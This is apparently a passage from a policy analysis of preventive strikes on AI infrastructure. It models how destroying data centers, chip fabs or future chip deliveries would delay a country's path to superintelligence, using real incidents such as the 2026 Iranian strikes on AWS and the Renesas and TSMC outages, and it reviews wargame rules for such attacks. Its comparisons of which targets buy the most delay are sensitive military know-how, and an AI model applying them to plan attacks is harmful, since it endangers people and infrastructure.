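The model measures AI progress in effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good AI with half as many calculations, each chip counts double. If a country triples its number of chips in a year and makes its software four times as efficient, its effective compute is 12 times what it was.

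The modeler first chooses how much effective compute a country needs to train a particular kind of AI, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. These targets come from the AI Futures Project. The model's forecast of the world's compute is by Romeo Dean, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, and each country's share comes from public data on chips and data centers.

The estimates of software progress come from another AI Futures Project model, in which progress depends partly on hardware. Researchers need chips to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run AIs that help with the research. Destroying chips therefore reduces effective compute immediately and slows later software improvements. It doesn't undo improvements researchers have already made.

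The modeler represented an attack by removing compute from the forecast and recalculating when the country would reach the target. The delay is the difference between the new date and the old one. The modeler varied the share of national compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply, whether the attacks continued, and whether the government gave its surviving chips to one project.

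### Minimal, medium and maximal attacks

A minimal attack hits only the largest data centers or only the chip supply. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's current compute has very little effect on when it reaches superintelligence, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's. Attacking the chip supply instead produces a peak delay almost ten times as long. The modeler assumes the attacker destroys the plants of TSMC and of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. That would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the makers of fast memory were undamaged.

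A medium attack hits both data centers and the chip supply. Hitting both doesn't raise the peak delay by much, but the attack stays effective for longer as superintelligence approaches, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.

The modeler thinks an attacker already bombing a rival's mainland would take on little extra risk by bombing fabs too. That seems too optimistic, since the most important fabs are in Taiwan. By bombing them, China would start a second war, and the United States would destroy its own main source of chips.

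In a maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the rival's compute, cripples its chip supply, and then destroys 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month. This is by far the most effective of the three attacks, but the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear power for years, and the two sides would find it much harder to make peace.

None of the attacks that began in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years, so the five-year end of the range applies only to attacks that begin earlier.

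The modeler conservatively estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, each of which might contain several buildings to hit separately. Even this may be too low for an attack on 90 percent of a country's compute. In September 2026, *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 percent for December, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The database omits many smaller data centers. Most of its sites are American, so if its coverage of the United States is similar to the global figure, an attacker who destroyed every listed American site would still fall well short of 90 percent of the country's compute.

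### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why attacks on data centers buy much less time than attacks on fabs. It is only an illustration and ignores software progress.

A country that starts with 1 unit of compute and triples its stock every year has 3^t units after t years. This growth rate is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

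By time t, the country has received 3^t − 1 units of new chips. If an attack at the start destroys a fraction d of the stock and cuts all later deliveries by a fraction f, the country has

S(t) = (1 − d) + (1 − f)(3^t − 1).

Setting S(t) equal to 3 and solving for t gives

t = log₃[1 + (2 + d)/(1 − f)],

and the delay is t − 1, because the country would have reached 3 units after one year anyway.

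| Attack | Equation to solve | Time to reach 3 units | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 3^t − 0.9 = 3 | 1.24 years | About 3 months |
| Cut deliveries by 90% | 1 + 0.1(3^t − 1) = 3 | 2.77 years | About 1.8 years |
| Do both | 0.1 × 3^t = 3 | 3.10 years | About 2.1 years |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of the remaining deliveries | 0.1 + 0.01(3^t − 1) = 3 | 5.16 years | About 4.2 years |

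The country loses nine tenths of its chips but makes up the loss with about three extra months of deliveries, because two thirds of the compute it would have had a year later hasn't arrived yet. The fab attack delays it seven times as long.

Combining the attacks adds only about four months to the delay from the fab attack alone. The last row roughly represents the maximal attack, in which only a tenth of the chips get made and the attacker destroys nine tenths of those.

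The combined attack leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had from then on. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about one to two years, a little less than the 2.1 years in the example. That rule of thumb describes a gap between two countries, where advances in one soon spread to the other. A bombed country could also copy its rivals, so one to two years may be closer to the truth.

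### The timing problem

The example assumes the attack comes one year before the country would have reached its target. Changing that date affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. In the table, the target is always the amount of compute the country would have had at the end of the period in the first column.

| Time left when the attack comes | Delay from destroying 90% of the stock | Delay from cutting deliveries by 90% | Delay from both |
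|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 6 months | 25 months |

An attack on fabs works best early, when most of the compute the rival will need doesn't exist yet. A month before the end, nearly all of it is already in data centers, and attacking fabs delays the rival only a quarter as long as it would have two years earlier. Bombing data centers becomes more useful as the target approaches, but it never delays the rival by as much as eight months.

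The earlier an attack came, the less evidence there would be to justify it. Two years before superintelligence, a government would have only weaker AIs and disputed forecasts to go on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states will start preventive wars over superintelligence, one being that it is still only a theoretical possibility. It would be hard to persuade a president to destroy chip plants over an AI that nobody expected to exist for another two years.

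Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion, in which AIs take over AI research, as a red line. An attacker who waits for it has solid evidence of danger, but by then the rival may already have most of the chips it needs. The attacker would then have to bomb data centers on the rival's mainland, which is more dangerous than disrupting the chip supply and buys less time.

A government also can't tell which row of the table applies. If it thinks superintelligence is two years away when it is actually three months away, an attack on fabs causes a delay of about one year instead of the expected two. In the example, the delay from the combined attack doesn't depend on timing, so that attack would protect against this mistake, but it is also the largest and most provocative of the three. In the full model, even a combined attack causes less delay as superintelligence approaches, probably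 because software is by then improving fast enough to make up for missing chips.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

So far the calculation has used a country's total compute, but the attacker cares about the rival's best AI project, which normally has only part of that total. The attacked government could respond with compute centralization, which means transferring the country's surviving compute to its leading project. The modeler assumes that the project receives 90 percent of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries, and uses them all for AI research.

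If the project had a share s of national compute before the attack and receives a share c afterward, its compute changes by a factor of

c(1 − d)/s.

Suppose the leading project has 25 percent of national compute and the attacker hits only fabs. No existing chips are lost, so d = 0 and the project has 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as much compute as it had the day before. Without the attack, growing that much would have taken more than a year, even with its compute tripling every year. The attack has therefore brought the project closer to superintelligence, at least until the shortage of new chips slows it down.

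The same thing can happen after an attack on data centers. The factor stays above 1 as long as d is less than 1 − s/c, which is 72 percent in this example, so an attacker could destroy 70 percent of a country's chips and still leave its leading project slightly better off.

Centralization also shortens the delay from the combined attack, from 2.1 years to 0.9, because having 3.6 times the share of a smaller total is equivalent to log₃ 3.6, or about 1.2, years of growth. The modeler assumes that the leading company had been using 37 percent of its compute to serve customers. If it stopped doing that too, the delay would be about six months. This is close to the result of the full model, where immediate centralization nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack.

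A blockade of Taiwan could therefore backfire on China. If it frightened the American government into giving one company most of the country's chips, that company might have more compute than if China had done nothing.

The 25 percent share was probably a bit high for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. Google owned about a quarter, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's total. The smaller the leading project's share, the more it gains from centralization. But the leaders' shares are likely to grow. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the leading project already had half of the national total, centralization would multiply its compute by 1.8 at most.

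A government that had combined its AI projects before the attack couldn't respond by combining them again. In "Plan B", the United States combines its projects at the start, so an attack on its compute would cause closer to the full 2.1 years of delay.

Taking control of the chips might be fairly easy, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using them well would be harder, because the chips have different designs and are in many places. A project whose software runs on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it for Google's. Other companies would also lose the computers that run their products. A 90 percent transfer is near the upper limit of what a government could do, and an immediate one is hard to imagine.

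### Why China is in a worse position

China would gain more than the United States from slowing its rival, because it has far less compute. But it is less able to carry out a successful attack.

Aqib Zakaria, writing in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that China had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. The plausible range is wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The central estimate breaks down as follows:

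| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented remotely, from data centers abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino works backward from the AI services that China runs and also arrives at 2.8 million. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because Corvino has to assume what share of China's chips is in use at any moment, and plausible values give totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

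The model starts from the 14 percent figure and reduces China's share to 9 percent by the time of an attack, assuming the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote rental.

About two thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips, many of which TSMC makes. If China destroyed TSMC's plants to slow the United States, it would lose much of its own supply. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which is higher than Zakaria's estimate. The United States could reduce some of China's compute without an attack by ordering American cloud companies to stop renting chips to Chinese customers.

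China would also have to destroy many more sites, most of them an ocean away, with a military much less able to fight far from home. The United States could respond by destroying China's compute. If both countries lost 90 percent of their compute, the American lead would be as large as before, and China would have made an enemy of the country most likely to build superintelligence.

Another calculation with invented numbers shows how short China's advantage might be even if the United States didn't retaliate. It assumes that the United States has 86 units of compute and China has 14. The American figure is generous because it includes every other country's chips. An attack that destroys 90 percent of the American stock leaves 8.6 units, which puts China ahead. If deliveries to both countries continue on a schedule that would have tripled their original stocks in a year, the United States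 retakes the lead in less than four weeks.

China could also cut American deliveries by 90 percent by destroying the fabs, but this would start a war with a nuclear power. If China lost the two thirds of its own deliveries that come from abroad as a result, the United States would be ahead again after about nine months.

The modeler points out that a nuclear-armed country with no AI industry would have no data centers of its own to lose, and it might threaten both leaders' projects to win a place in negotiations.

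### Which way the assumptions push the result

Small changes to the example move the delay from the combined attack a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Delay from the combined attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 2.5 years |
| Fabs return to their original schedule after two years | 1.2 years |
| Software efficiency triples every year despite the attack | 1.0 year |

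When compute grows more slowly, lost chips take longer to replace. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with weak signs of a further slowdown. If the slower growth continues, the delays will be somewhat longer than the example suggests.

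The modeler assumes that the attacked country keeps building on its original schedule and that its government pays if investors won't. Private investors and insurers would probably not want to replace a billion-dollar building that a foreign military had just destroyed. The government would need a lot of money, since spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. The delay would be longer if the money ran short or the government decided to stop racing.

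**Software progress** is probably the largest source of uncertainty. Fast progress shortens the delay if researchers can achieve it without many chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some advances don't depend on large computing clusters in particular places, so it is hard to see how MAIM would stop them. A shortage of chips might also push researchers to use them more efficiently. But if progress depends heavily on large experiments, or on AIs that need chips to do research, an attack slows software progress too, and the delay is longer than in the last row of the table. The full model includes some of this dependence, but nobody has seen how AI research responds to the sudden loss of most of a country's compute.

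Epoch AI found that the cost of running an AI at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. This doesn't establish how long destroying compute would delay AI development, because some of the drop comes from cheaper chips, and the cost of running a finished AI is different from the cost of training a better one.

**Power.** The model covers attacks on compute but not on power supplies. New chips need electricity, so damage to power supplies would, like an attack on fabs, prevent new compute from coming online. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a data center by years, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a data center gets power affects its return more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Attacks on power would lengthen the delay,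 but they would also cut off homes and hospitals and make severe retaliation more likely.

The model also leaves out deaths among the people who design AIs and run data centers. These deaths would lengthen the delay, especially while only a few people know how to train the most advanced systems. The effect would shrink as AIs took over more of the research.

Ignoring chips in storage makes the estimated delay too long. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million to 16 million were in operation. An attack on data centers would miss the rest, and an attack on fabs wouldn't affect installations until companies had used up those chips. If deliveries in the example continued normally for three months before falling by 90 percent, the delay from the fab attack would be 1.6 years instead of 1.8.

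**The length of the outage.** In the example, deliveries stay 90 percent below schedule until the country reaches its target, which takes about three years in the combined attack. The table shows that a full recovery after two years would remove almost half of the delay. Assuming a full recovery understates the delay, because a rebuilt plant would return to its old size, not to the size it would have reached by then. The delay would probably be between 1.2 and 2.1 years.

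### What the attacker could do with the time

The modeler argues that delay gained by force is worth less than the same delay gained by agreement. A government that attacked because it feared an uncontrollable AI would want safety researchers to use the extra time. But the attacked country would have a new reason to put its AI project under military control and to favor capabilities that could defeat the next attack. A government that attacked because it feared domination would have shown its rival that it was a real threat, so the rival would be less likely to treat it generously after winning anyway.

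A country that is certain to lose the race may still have a reason to attack, because it may prefer two tense years of delay to no delay, particularly if it uses them to bargain. The modeler suggests that China could use the threat of further strikes to demand inspections of American AI projects, although the United States would then demand inspections in China. The two governments would have to agree before the delay ended, and the attacked country would get new chips every month they negotiated.

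## What real damage to data centers and fabs shows

The delay estimates treat compute as either running or gone. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers run by Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and six months later the company was still working out what it could repair.

In an account of a game, a data center "destroyed" by missiles could be in any of several conditions. It may be offline with its machines intact, perhaps because the power is out, and can return to service within hours or days. The building or its cooling may need months of repair, after which most of the chips still work. Or the chips may be ruined, and the owner has to wait for new ones.

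Suppose an attack shuts down 90 of a country's 100 units of compute, and 30 come back within a week, 30 after six months and 30 never. The country loses 90 percent of its compute at first, but only 30 percent permanently. The modeled delays are based on the full 90 percent being lost permanently.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The strikes came a day after American and Israeli attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran fired a barrage of drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and other Gulf states on Sunday, March 1. Drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war. The strikes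 disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

AWS at first expected a short outage. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), from a site that tracks outages, preserves the company's updates from the first days. On March 2 they still referred to a "localized power issue", and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's first confirmation of direct hits about a day and a half after the first site lost power. On March 3, Fortune (2026) reported that AWS was making progress with recovery in the UAE. The company's expectations for the UAE changed as follows:

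| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What AWS expected in the UAE |
|---|---|
| March 2, morning | Recovery in "multiple hours" |
| March 2, afternoon | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one of three zones is unrecoverable; no date for the other two |

The April estimate comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), which counted 37 services still disrupted that week. AWS had reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, so the problem at the UAE sites was more than a service interruption from the start, although the first recovery estimates would have fit an interruption.

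Bahrain began with less damage but ended up worse. On March 2 only one zone there was without power, and AWS was telling customers to restart their work in the others, according to updates copied by IsDown (2026). AWS confirmed another disruption after drone attacks later that month, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The last reported strike, in early April, put several zones out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it had "exhausted every option" for recovering what customers had left in Bahrain. The later strikes are probably the reason, although AWS hasn't said how much damage each one did.

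Repairs weren't straightforward even with a ceasefire. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Amazon would take a risk by starting repairs while the strikes might resume, and that a chip shortage could delay replacement parts. AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is now considering putting data centers underground.

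AWS has not said how many chips it lost, or how many of them were AI chips. Its September notice covers "resources and data", which could mean that the machines were ruined or that they work but can't be reconnected. If AWS needed six months to establish that its data was gone, a government looking at satellite images of a burned roof would have trouble telling whether the chips underneath still worked, and it might strike again to be sure.

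*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The American military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. So it isn't clear whether Iran achieved its stated purpose.

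News reports of the damage don't describe a separate military response to it. Any such response would be hard to identify, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and a ceasefire was in effect by the end of April. The strikes hit an American company's property in third countries, not the American mainland. They provide almost no evidence of how a nuclear power would respond if a war began with a strike on its data centers.

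### Why a training run is harder to move

AWS said in September that most of its customers had been able to restart their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy. Losing one region and much of another evidently did little harm to the business as a whole. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years.

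This recovery depended on how a commercial cloud works. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers or groups of them, so that one accident doesn't stop everything. It designed its main storage service to survive the loss of any single zone. When the first UAE zone lost power, the service kept working normally, and errors rose only after a second zone failed.

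The design works well against accidents. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, two particular zones will both fail in about one month in 10,000. In a war the failures aren't independent, because whoever attacks one zone may well attack another. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers recovered because they could move to a region the war hadn't reached.

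A bank or a delivery company needs only a tiny part of Amazon's capacity, so another region can usually run its workload, but a company training a frontier AI model may need most of a very large site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems that have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The largest are now far bigger. Chips training the same model constantly exchange results, which is much easier when they share a building and a fast network.

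The operators of a training run save the partly trained model at intervals. If they store a copy elsewhere, an attack costs them perhaps hours of finished work. Their real problem is finding another site that can continue the run. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A company whose next-best site has a fraction r of the lost site's capacity therefore falls back by about

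7 × log₂(1/r) months

on that trend, if it has lost the record holder. With r = 1/4, this is 14 months. The figure measures the size of the largest single site, and the setback to the AI itself could be a good deal smaller.

The company could run the remaining chips for longer, or take chips away from its customers. It could also split the training among several sites, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. But all of these options need chips that the attacker missed, and in 2026 few companies have many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Running finished models for customers is more like ordinary cloud work, because each request can go to a different data center.

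The AWS strikes are therefore good evidence that damage to a data center can last much longer than its owner first expects, but they give little reason to think an AI company would recover as easily as Amazon's customers did.

### Fires and earthquakes at chip plants

Nobody has bombed a leading-edge fab, so the evidence on chip plants comes from accidents and natural disasters.

On March 19, 2021, a fire broke out at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars. It burned about 600 square meters of the clean room, the dust-free space where the machines stand. That was about 5 percent of the floor, but smoke and soot spread well beyond the burned area. Renesas restarted production on April 17 and returned to its pre-fire capacity in late June. Shipments took a few more weeks to recover because a wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips, spends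 weeks or months passing through the machines.

The same plant had recovered from worse damage after the March 2011 earthquake. It took nearly three months to restart, with as many as 2,500 people a day helping with repairs, and regained its earlier supply capacity around the end of September.

TSMC's stoppages were much shorter. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on April 3, 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. Its buildings and its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, were undamaged. The main loss was unfinished wafers that TSMC had to scrap. On January 21, 2025, a weaker earthquake of magnitude 6.4 struck closer to its southern plants. It cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) after insurance, compared with about NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake.

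| Event | Restart | Return to earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Naka, earthquake, 2011 | 12 weeks | About 6 months |
| Naka, fire, 2021 | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| TSMC, earthquake, 2024 | Most machines within 10 hours | 3 days |
| TSMC, earthquake, 2025 | Within days | TSMC expected quarterly sales near the low end of its forecast |

The two TSMC cases were mainly interruptions, while Naka needed repairs both times. In none of the four did the company lose the plant.

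This difference greatly changes the modeled delay. In the earlier worked example, a lasting 90 percent cut in chip deliveries a year before the target delays the country by 21 months. If the plants return to their original schedule after three months, roughly as Naka did after the fire, the delay is about one month. An attack that only damaged the fabs could therefore start a war while gaining little delay.

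These recoveries are probably faster than a wartime one would be. Engineers design Taiwanese and Japanese plants to withstand earthquakes, and an attacker, unlike an earthquake, could target the parts that had just been repaired. Renesas also had help from equipment makers whose other customers were mostly unharmed, whereas after an attack on several plants, the owners would all want the same machines at once. Naka makes older, simpler chips than those used for AI, so some of its equipment was easier to replace. However, a government that thought it was about to lose the race to AGI would spend far more than Renesas could, and might accept a plant that wasted half its wafers.

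### Replacing a plant

A damaged fab keeps most of what took years to assemble. The building still stands, most of the machines need only cleaning and adjustment, and the engineers know how the line ran before the damage. If a fab is destroyed, its owner has to build a new clean room, buy and install hundreds of machines, and run test wafers until enough of the chips work.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024, even though it was built in peacetime and TSMC already had a working process to copy. In 2023 the company postponed the opening, blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan. After a war in Taiwan, some of those technicians might be dead or unable to leave, and those who could leave would have several plants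 to rebuild.

Lithography machines are the other main limit. ASML sold 44 of the most advanced kind in 2024. If a war destroyed 100, replacing them would take more than two years at that rate, even if ASML sold none to anyone else. Each machine weighs well over 100 tons and contains parts from many specialist suppliers, so ASML couldn't easily double its output in an emergency. Companies could move machines from surviving fabs, but those fabs would then make fewer chips.

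The limits partly overlap, because a company can order machines while it builds the clean room and trains staff. Three to five years seems a reasonable guess for the time needed to replace a destroyed leading-edge plant. This estimate supports the delay model's assumption that losing the main fabs would cut the chip supply for years, provided the plants really are destroyed.

### Compute in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia

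The number of data centers destroyed is a poor guide to how much compute a country has lost, because data centers vary so much in size. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus's working chips are equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

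Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is the largest in the world. It has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even at the top of the confidence range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The gap should remain wide for some time, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028.

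Horinger's chips equal about 3 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China, and Colossus 2 would equal 40 percent of it. China's compute is spread over many sites, including rented ones abroad, so losing one of its largest data centers would hardly change the total. The loss would still be expensive, since Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion.

The United States could lose far more compute at a single site, but could also replace it sooner. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. If all of each company's output went to replacing its country's lost site, Nvidia would need 14/25, or 56 percent, of the time that Huawei needed. This comparison is rough because both companies have other customers, and Nvidia could not replace the lost compute this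 way if the attack had also stopped production in Taiwan.

AI computing is much more concentrated than ordinary computing. Losing a few hundred ordinary data centers would cause a government serious economic problems, but losing just a few of the very largest AI sites might leave it with no single site able to train its next model, even if most of its chips survived.

### Copies and published methods

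None of these kinds of damage erases a trained model if its owner has stored a copy somewhere safe. A model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The AWS customers who lost data in September had kept it only in the damaged places. An AI company could make the same mistake with its model weights out of a reasonable fear of theft, since a spy could steal any extra copy. Keeping its best model in one guarded building would protect it well from theft, but a missile could destroy the only copy. The company could avoid most of this risk by storing a few encrypted copies in distant places, as long as the keys also survived the attack.

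Methods are even harder to destroy. Researchers around the world have read the published ones, and the unpublished ones are in the company's code and its employees' heads. A country that lost most of its chips could therefore still run its newest model, though fewer copies of it, and would know how to train the next one once it had the hardware.

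## Whether the rules made strikes look too easy

After a real attack on a data center, the owner may need months to learn what still works, whereas a facilitator in an exercise can decide this in seconds. If the ruling is too generous to the attacker, players could conclude that bombing compute is easier or more useful than it would be in reality.

### Who decides what an attack achieves

Some wargames give players a fixed list of moves and have rules for the result of each. In others, players can propose any move and a moderator decides what happens. Attacks in AGI exercises mostly work the second way, so their results depend heavily on the moderator's judgment.

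| Exercise | How an attack is resolved | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's "Day After" | No ruling, because the session ends in a recommendation | Format and scenario summaries |
| AI Futures Project | Facilitator's ruling, with dice when the result is uncertain; at least one game tracked shares of compute | A general description |
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitator's ruling, team scores and dice | Introductory slides and an early design, but no complete rulebook |
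| The Endgame | Game master's ruling, with no count of resources | A participant's description |
| Contrary Sim | An AI game master's ruling, without dice | A short introduction for players |

Contrary Sim is a five-team game, inspired by *AI 2027*, from Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm.

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator who tells the story normally also makes the rulings, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say take "significant on-the-spot judgement". They acknowledge that facilitators who helped design the game push its story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. They describe two ways to make rulings less personal. One is a "white cell", a person or group that only adjudicates, and the other is a matrix that scores a move by the resources a team commits to it.

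Dice limit this discretion only if the facilitator has to follow a rule about how to use them. According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. The slides don't specify how many dice an attack gets or how many successes it needs. With n dice, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

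An attack that needs one success has a 70 percent chance with three dice and a 94 percent chance with seven. If it needs two successes, the chance with three dice falls to 26 percent. A facilitator could therefore make the same attack likely or unlikely by changing how many successes it needs. The slides may not match the rules used in every session, since CSER counts five distinct versions of the game.

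### The attack on Alphabet

The most detailed public account of a ruling on a physical attack comes from an online game of Intelligence Rising, which the facilitator and several players wrote up. The target was a company's headquarters, not a data center or a fab, but the attack was meant to stop AGI.

Alphabet openly researched AGI, breaking a US-led agreement under which the major players had stopped most work on more capable AI. China responded by committing three points of hard power to a military attack on the company, and seven points of cyber power to damaging its servers and blocking an American military response. The conventional attack hit Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Alphabet was left with one point of AI talent, the score for its researchers, and its last attempt to build AGI failed.

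The United States retaliated on a larger scale, using strategic nuclear weapons to weaken China's technology companies and cyber forces. China still won, because its cyber power was already widely distributed. After another dice roll, it built advanced AI safely and used it to entrench its rule over the world. The United States was close to collapse. The facilitator did not explore the aftermath much and assumed that other countries were relatively unaffected.

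The person playing China at first considered only anonymous cyberattacks. The player says the facilitator then mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. This is the clearest published evidence of a facilitator making a physical attack look easier. The facilitator's judgment may have been reasonable, since Alphabet had broken an international agreement and the American government had ignored the breach. But the player could have decided differently if warned that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

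The rules also made it hard to stop Alphabet without a foreign attack. The American team had used both its actions for the round by the time it realized what Alphabet was doing. One American player later thought of ordering the military to take over the company, but had only about two minutes to come up with the idea and wasn't sure the facilitator would allow it.

### Finding and hitting the targets

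Perfect knowledge of targets would remove one of the main difficulties of a preventive attack. China came close to having it in the Alphabet game because the company announced its AGI research. Alphabet's player had wanted to keep the work secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator thought Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project and that a die roll should have decided whether it did, but had not expected the move.

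An attacker can know that a rival is building AGI without knowing where its chips are. Even a good public database misses many data centers, though a company's headquarters is easy to find. No published exercise is known to have given an attacker a complete list of sites. The account of "Optimal China", the game with the missile strike, leaves out how the attacker chose its targets, so the attacker may or may not have known every location.

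**One move can represent dozens of attacks** in at least two of the games. A team in Intelligence Rising can attack with one of its two actions, and The Endgame set no explicit limit on what a team could do in a turn. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which presents the delay model, assumes that a serious attack would have several dozen targets.

Suppose there are 36 equally large sites, and an attack on each has a 70 percent chance of success. If the facilitator makes one roll for the whole campaign, the attacker has a 70 percent chance of destroying everything. If each site gets its own roll, the attacker still destroys 70 percent of the sites on average, but has only about a 1 in 500 chance of destroying at least 33 of them. The single roll makes near-total success far too common, but it also makes complete failure too common, so the average result isn't biased toward the attacker. Real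 attacks would fall between the two cases, because a surprise or a bad plan would affect many sites at once.

The larger problem may be that players can order a strike in a single move without seeing how large a war it would involve. A player who has to name 36 targets on the territory of a nuclear power can see this more easily than one who writes "strike the data centers." The modeler expects leaders to find a strike more acceptable if it needs only a handful of targets, partly because they could call it limited and offer negotiations at the same time. A one-line order can give players the impression that a strike is that small even when the real attack would be enormous.

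The published accounts of these attacks don't mention air defense, though the facilitators might have included it in the odds. In the Alphabet game, China's cyberattack was supposed to block an American military response, possibly including air defenses. Still, a conventional Chinese attack on California would have to cross an ocean and get past the American military, and the account doesn't describe any difficulty in doing either.

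Whether this matters depends on the target. In the earlier worked example, where compute triples every year and the rival is a year from its goal, reducing the damage from 90 to 70 percent has these effects:

| Target | Delay if 90 percent is lost | Delay if 70 percent is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data centers | About 3 months | About 2 months |
| Deliveries of new chips | About 21 months | About 10 months |

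Ignoring air defense would therefore exaggerate the value of attacking fabs much more than the value of attacking data centers. A designer can't get a realistic success rate from the delay model, because it takes the percentage of compute destroyed as an input and doesn't estimate the chance of destroying that much.

### What happens to the damaged side

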